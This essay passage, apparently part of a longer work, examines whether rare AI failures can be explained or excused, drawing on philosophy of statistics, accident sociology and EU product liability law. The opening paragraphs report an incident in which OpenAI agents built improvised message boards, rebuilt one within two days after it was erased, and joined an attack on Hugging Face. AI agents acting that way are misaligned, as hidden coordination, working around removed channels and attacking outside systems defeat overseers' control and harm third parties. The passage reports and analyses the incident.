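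The other comparison is harder to interpret. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the two models are comparable in scale, so a large difference in behaviour would probably come from their training. But the 95% doesn't show that their behaviour differed, because it also depends on how many agents OpenAI launched on each model. If OpenAI launched 19 agents on the internal model for every one on Sol, the two models were about equally likely to join. If it launched equal numbers on each, the internal model was about 19 times as likely. Wijk and colleagues give the number of agents only as tens of thousands across several models, so outsiders can't calculate either model's rate.

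Even with those numbers, it would be difficult to separate training from circumstances in this case. The internal model was still in training while a weakness in OpenAI's software let agents exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI found that training had reinforced improvised communication between agents, and that its more serious forms became much more common during one training run. The weakness was part of the environment, but it also affected what the model learned. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the software and erased the old message board. Within two days, agents running on the same model had found another way to communicate and started a new board.

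## Can a failure be explained without being treated as expected?

OpenAI attributed the attack on Hugging Face to a rare combination of circumstances. But the company was running tens of thousands of agents, so a critic could reply that an unlikely combination was bound to occur eventually. Any company with a large service could say the same about almost any failure. Whether this explains the failure, and whether it excuses anyone, depends on what people mean by "expected."

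### Four senses of the word

"Expected" can mean at least four things:

- The failure was likely on this occasion, given this input and this system.
- A failure was almost certain to occur somewhere, because people use the system so often.
- The failure was normal for the system, so it needs no special explanation.
- The failure was within what people had to accept. They were not entitled to count on anything better.

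A teacher may tell her class that she expects everyone to hand in their homework on Friday while being fairly sure that three pupils won't. The two are consistent because she is telling the pupils what she requires of them, not predicting what they will do.

The tenfold error by the clinics' assistant was expected in one sense but not in another. It was unlikely on that occasion, since the assistant gets 98% of such messages right. But with a base rate of one in a million, at least one tenfold error was almost certain over ten million conversations. The mother was still entitled to count on a correct answer, because she had asked a simple question about a dose she copied from a bottle. It is harder to decide whether the error was normal for the assistant, because the same model, working as it always does, gives both right and wrong answers.

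The two senses of "expected" can also differ in the other direction. If a user asks the assistant to guess whether an unborn baby is a boy or a girl, it will be wrong about half the time, but the user can't complain. Hempel's high-probability requirement concerned only how probable an event was, so someone can reject it and explain an unlikely error without taking a view on what the mother could count on.

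### The argument from numbers

If people use a service a billion times and each use independently has a one in a million chance of failing, at least one is practically certain to fail. But the chance that any particular use fails is still only one in a million.

The size of the service explains why the developer has failures to deal with, but it doesn't explain any particular one. If the clinics had served only the mother, her message would have had the same 2% chance of a wrong answer. Under Woodward's test, a factor explains an outcome only if the outcome depends on it, so the other conversations are irrelevant to hers unless they changed the computation, as a larger batch can.

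*The inverse gambler's fallacy* (Hacking, 1987) named a closely related mistake. In the ordinary gambler's fallacy, someone who has seen no double six for a long time thinks one is due. In the inverse version, a gambler walks into a room, sees the players roll a double six, and concludes they must have been rolling for hours.

Suppose the gambler thinks it equally likely that the players have rolled once or 50 times. The roll she sees had a 1 in 36 chance of being a double six in either case, so it gives her no reason to favour 50. But suppose a friend tells her only that a double six came up at some point in the evening. The chance of at least one double six is about 3% with one roll and 76% with 50, so she should now be about 96% confident that there were 50 rolls.

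Hacking was writing about cosmology. The laws and starting conditions of our universe seem finely tuned for life, and some people take this as evidence that there are many universes. According to *Is Fine-Tuning Evidence for a Multiverse?*, Hacking raised his objection against the physicist John Wheeler's theory of an oscillating universe, and the philosopher Roger White later extended it to every kind of multiverse. White argued that many universes would make it more likely that some universe allows life, but no more likely that this one does.

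Not everyone accepts this use of the fallacy. *Finetuning, many worlds, and the 'inverse gambler's fallacy'* (2005) agrees with Hacking that some such inferences are fallacious, but denies that the arguments for many universes are among them. Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, argues that whether these arguments are fallacious depends on the procedure that selected the universe for observation. In the dice example, if the players had agreed to fetch the gambler from the next room only when someone rolled a double six, being fetched would give her the same information as her friend's message, and she should conclude that there had probably been many rolls.

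The selection procedure matters in the same way when a developer finds a failure. Suppose a tester tries 100 ordinary conversations and finds a tenfold error in one of them. She should suspect that the error rate is much higher than the company thinks, at least for the kind of message she tried. If the true rate were one in a million, the chance of an error in 100 conversations would be only about one in 10,000. That chance would be the same even if the assistant had ten million conversations a day with other people, so a manager should not be reassured by the assistant's heavy use.

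The manager would be right if the same error had been reported by a complaints desk that receives a complaint about every failure in those ten million conversations. At a rate of one in a million, the desk should receive about ten such complaints a day, so one more is no reason to revise the estimate.

### What statistics alone can explain

Large numbers explain some facts about groups. Lange (2022), in *In Defense of Really Statistical Explanations*, argues that some scientific explanations are purely statistical and describe no causes. He calls these "really statistical" explanations and holds that only facts about groups have them.

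The psychologist Daniel Kahneman discusses an example involving kidney cancer in the United States. The counties with the highest rates tend to have small populations, and so do the counties with the lowest. Small samples produce extreme results more often than large ones, so this pattern would appear even if everyone in the country had the same risk.

The clinics could easily show the same pattern. Suppose some branches receive 100 messages a year with a needless zero, others receive 10,000, and the assistant gets 2% of them wrong at every branch. About 13% of the small branches will have no errors, and about one in 20 will have an error rate of 5% or more. Nearly all the large branches will have rates between 1.7% and 2.3%. A manager who ranked the branches would find small ones at both the top and the bottom, and might waste weeks looking for what the best ones did right.

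Another such phenomenon is regression toward the mean, in which an extreme result that is partly due to chance tends to be followed by a less extreme one. If a service averages 70 independent failures a week, its worst week of the year will typically have about 89, and the next week should have about 70 again. A developer who rewrites the system prompt after the worst week will see failures fall by about a fifth, on average, even if the new prompt has no effect.

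Philosophers disagree about what makes these explanations work. Roski argued in 2021 that the supposed examples are either disguised causal explanations or not explanations at all. If they are not explanations, the fact about small samples shows that there was nothing to explain, because the small counties aren't special. Lange replied that it is reasonable to ask why the pattern occurs and that the statistical fact answers the question. Lange had earlier claimed that anything we can explain as regression we could in principle also explain by listing all the causal histories involved. Witteveen (2019), in *Regression explanation and statistical autonomy*, agrees that regression explanations are in some way independent of causes but thinks Lange misunderstands that independence.

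All of them advise the manager to stop looking for a special cause in the small branches. Lange's view seems more natural here, since the manager wanted to know why small branches fill both ends of the list and now knows. But a developer can't use it to explain a single harmful answer by the size of the service, and on this point Lange's view doesn't conflict with Woodward's.

### Improbable or abnormal?

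To use the third sense of "expected", we need to say what is normal for a system. An obvious answer is that "normal" means "frequent". In *What Else Justification Could Be*, the philosopher Martin Smith argues that there is another kind of normality, related to explanation.

Smith imagines that a random number generator sets the background of his computer screen each time he turns it on. One value in a million makes it red and all the others make it blue. He turns on the computer and leaves the room before looking. Bruce, who knows nothing about the generator, walks in and sees a blue screen. Smith's evidence makes it 99.9999% likely that the screen is blue. Bruce's evidence gives a lower probability, because people sometimes misperceive colours. Yet Bruce can simply say that the screen is blue, while Smith should say only that it almost certainly is.

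Smith traces the difference to what would follow if each of them were wrong. An error by Bruce would be abnormal, because there would have to be some explanation for it, such as colour blindness or a strange light in the room. If Smith were wrong, the red number would simply have come up. That would be improbable but not abnormal, since it needs no more explanation than any other number coming up.

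In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, Smith considers ticket 72 in a fair lottery of 100 tickets. If it won, its owner would be surprised, but nobody would look for a special reason why. On Smith's definition, evidence normically supports a claim if it would take more explanation for the evidence to be true and the claim false than for both to be true. The odds in a lottery therefore don't normically support the claim that a ticket has lost, however many tickets there are.

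Abnormal things can also be frequent. In another of Smith's examples, Tim would normally be home by six, but roadworks delay him day after day. He may be late more often than not, but each late arrival can be explained by something that interferes with his usual journey.

There is a good case for classing a rare model failure with lottery results. The software drew 0.991 for the mother's answer, which was no stranger than drawing 0.5. No part broke and nothing interfered with the computation. The case is stronger for a service where every message has the same one in a million chance of failing, because not even a detail like the needless zero sets the failed message apart.

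The argument for calling the failure abnormal starts with what the engineers found. The zero in "5.0ml" made the error far more likely, and the badly scanned leaflets explained why the zero had that effect. Unlike a lottery, or the coloured background that someone set up to make one value in a million red, the assistant was not deliberately designed to write "50" in 2% of its answers. A parent who hears that the assistant misread a simple label will ask what went wrong, and the engineers can explain the effect of the zero and the leaflets.

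Each argument is partly right. Smith's definition compares a claim with a particular body of evidence, so the verdict can change as the evidence grows. An error needs explaining to someone who knows only that the assistant read "5.0ml" and replied, but an engineer who knows about the zero, the leaflets and the 2% needs no further explanation except the draw. The 2% remains abnormal because it came from something that interfered with an otherwise accurate model. It would still be abnormal if the clinics introduced the form and it made such errors daily, much as Tim's lateness is with the roadworks.

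Calling an error bad luck also has a drawback for the developer, because it implies that users should not treat any single answer as settled. Smith is inclined to apply the same standard to belief as to verdicts, so that people may believe something outright only if their evidence normically supports it. If wrong doses are like winning tickets, a parent who receives an answer is in the ticket holder's position. She may think the dose is very probably right, but she should check it before she pours.

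Smith does not give a full account of what requires explanation, which leaves one difficulty open. Human perception may be noisy too. If random variation between nerve cells occasionally made Bruce's brain register the wrong colour, some of his errors would need no more explanation than the red number does, and the contrast between looking and calculating the odds would be less sharp than it first appears. Developers know that a language model has such noise because they add it themselves.

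*Why Throwing 92 Heads in a Row Is Not Surprising*, also by Smith, extends the argument by defending a claim from Tom Stoppard's play *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead*. After a coin lands heads 92 times in a row, Guildenstern eventually suggests that this should surprise nobody, since each toss was as likely to land heads as tails.

That may be true if the coin is certainly fair, but anyone who saw such a run ought to doubt that it was. Even if only one coin in a billion had two heads, 92 heads in a row would make a two-headed coin overwhelmingly more likely than a fair one. A developer who sees a cluster of failures should be just as cautious about putting it down to chance, because even if each failure is unremarkable at the assumed rate, the cluster is evidence against that rate.

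### Accidents that organisations come to live with

The sociologist Charles Perrow used "normal" differently in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open and was leaking cooling water, but a light in the control room suggested that it was shut. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply, which made the accident worse.

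Perrow argued that two features make such accidents inevitable. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each event leads to the next so quickly that nobody has time to step in. When a system has both features, he thought, adding safety devices may create more unexpected interactions. He called the resulting accidents normal because they arise from the way the system is built. He didn't mean that they are frequent or that they need no explanation, and his book explains many of them in detail.

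The Hugging Face attack fits part of this description, because impossible tasks, an improvised message board and a weakness in the software combined in a way OpenAI had not planned for. But the events weren't tightly coupled throughout. The first alert came 11 days before the events that led to the attack, so staff had plenty of time to stop the tests.

Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control raised a more general objection. These operations are complex and tightly coupled but have run for long periods with very few serious accidents, apparently because of careful training, constant checking and a willingness to let junior staff raise the alarm. A defender of Perrow can reply that an accident will still happen eventually, but this makes the theory hard to test, because no safe record would be long enough to count against it. Calling accidents inevitable also doesn't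 specify how often they will happen, and a developer needs to know whether to expect one every month or every century.

Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, studied how people can stop seeing a problem as a problem. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, although the design called for no damage. Each time, they analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and let the next flight go ahead. Damage that would once have stopped a launch gradually became familiar. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

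Safe flights were weak evidence for each decision, though they seemed to support it. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th mission, and by the rule of three, 24 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 12%.

In an AI company, the process might begin when a monitor flags an agent for writing to a file it shouldn't touch. The staff investigate, find no harm and close the case. After 50 such cases, they may stop investigating even though the agents are still breaking the rule. They would then be treating the failure as acceptable because they have come to expect it.

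Vaughan chose the Challenger case because it ended in disaster, which weakens her account. Organisations accept small deviations all the time, usually without harm, and often they are right to. Without knowing how many accepted deviations turn out to be harmless, we can't tell from Challenger how dangerous the habit is. NASA's loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 strengthens her case somewhat, because foam had been striking the shuttles for years and managers had come to treat it as routine. Still, two accidents at one agency aren't enough to estimate how often accepted deviations lead to disaster.

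### Does a known rate make harm foreseeable?

If the clinics know that one answer in a million contains a tenfold error, they can foresee the kind of harm such an error causes, though not which patient will receive one. In the law of negligence, under which people pay for harm they caused through carelessness, the test is usually whether a reasonable person would have foreseen harm of that kind.

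Foreseeing a harm doesn't always make someone liable for it. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and injured a woman on the road outside. Balls had left the ground only about six times in roughly 30 years. The House of Lords accepted that such an accident was foreseeable, but held that the club had not been negligent, because the risk was so small that a reasonable person could disregard it.

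In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1967), an engineer let oil leak from a ship into Sydney Harbour, where it caught fire. The risk of fire had seemed very small, but the Privy Council held the ship's operators liable because a reasonable engineer would have known of the risk and could have stopped the leak at no real cost.

Once the clinics knew about the needless zero, rarity alone would therefore be a poor excuse. They could change "5.0" to "5" before each message reached the model, which would cost almost nothing. If the assistant gives ten million answers a day, an error rate of one in a million produces about ten wrong doses daily, while the cricket club hit balls into the road far less often. The size of the service doesn't explain why the mother received a wrong answer, but it increases the number of people the clinics can expect to put at risk. If the clinics argue in their defense that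 such errors are bound to happen at that scale, they also admit that they foresaw them.

But a known rate doesn't settle who caused a particular injury. In 1941 a bus in Massachusetts forced a driver to swerve into a parked car, then drove on. Only one company ran a bus line on that street, so the bus more likely than not belonged to that company. A civil claim normally needs no more than that, but Smith reports that the courts refused to hold the company liable on the "mathematical chances". He explains this with his distinction between the improbable and the abnormal. If an eyewitness had wrongly named the company, the mistake would need an explanation, but no explanation would be needed if the bus happened to belong to someone else.

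Courts have not been entirely consistent. In 1980 a court in Michigan held the rental company Hertz liable for damage caused by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, because Hertz owned 90% of such trucks. Smith doubts that this evidence was purely statistical, and the logo does seem to make a difference.

Blame raises a similar problem. In *Statistical resentment*, Enoch and Spectre consider someone who learns that 95% of her co-workers badmouth each other. She can't reasonably resent a particular colleague on that basis, though she could if a reliable friend had told her what the colleague said.

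Suppose a parent gives a child ten times the right dose of a medicine after asking a chatbot, but can't remember which of two chatbots she used. If 90% of local parents use the same one, its developer is very probably responsible. On Smith's account, that isn't enough for a verdict, but a saved copy of the conversation would be, because if the copy were misleading, there would have to be an explanation, such as someone having altered or misfiled it.

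### The safety people are entitled to expect

The European Union's AI Act uses foreseeability more narrowly. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk AI systems will have to assess the risks of both intended use and such misuse. The definition concerns what people do with a system, not how the model errs. If the clinics offered the assistant only to explain opening hours, a parent who asked it about a dose would be misusing it in a foreseeable way, but a parent who types "5.0ml" into an assistant that answers questions about medicines is using it as intended.

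The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and its testing rules refer to probabilistic thresholds that the provider sets in advance. A low failure rate therefore counts in a provider's favour, although less so when the failure could kill someone.

Compensation falls under a different law, the Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. An assistant that the clinics launched in 2025 would fall under the older rules, which were less clear about whether software counted as a product.

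A product is defective under the Directive if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. Courts consider the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, taking into account how people can be expected to use the product, what its intended users need and whether it can keep learning after release. The test therefore uses "expect" in the fourth sense, so a manufacturer that predicted its failure rate perfectly could still have sold a defective product.

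The 1985 directive used much the same test, and an English court applied it strictly in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). The claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors had known that a small percentage of donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period they had no test to detect it. The judge still held that the infected blood was defective, because nobody had told the public about the risk and people were entitled to expect clean blood. Later English judges, in cases about artificial hips, rejected parts of this reasoning and allowed courts to weigh a product's benefits against its risks.

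The blood case helps the mother, but every patient at the clinics uses the same assistant, so she can't argue that she received a bad copy, the way a patient might receive an infected bag of blood. She would have to persuade a court that the assistant as a whole is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The clinics could answer that many medicines are safe enough to sell even though they harm a few patients, and that pharmacists misread doses too.

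The choice of reference class would matter a great deal in such a case. The error rate is one in a million across all answers, which sounds very safe, but one in 50 for people who, like the mother, copy a dose with a needless zero. She seems to have the better argument, because courts must by law consider foreseeable use, and people often copy what is on a label. But nobody can be sure how courts will choose between the two figures, since the new rules apply only to products released after 9 December 2026.

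The Directive also makes a defect easier to prove. If the mother shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the clinics to disclose relevant evidence, such as the saved conversation. The court must presume a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. It must also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect is likely. The clinics may try to rebut these presumptions. She would also need to show actual damage, such as an injury to her child, so she would have no claim if she noticed the wrong dose before giving it.

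A manufacturer can escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless national law has removed this defence. A developer therefore cannot rely on it just because its own tests, if of ordinary size, would probably miss a rare failure. The engineers found about 60 wrong doses by trying only 3,000 messages with a needless zero, so the clinics would have to argue that nobody could have thought of trying such messages.
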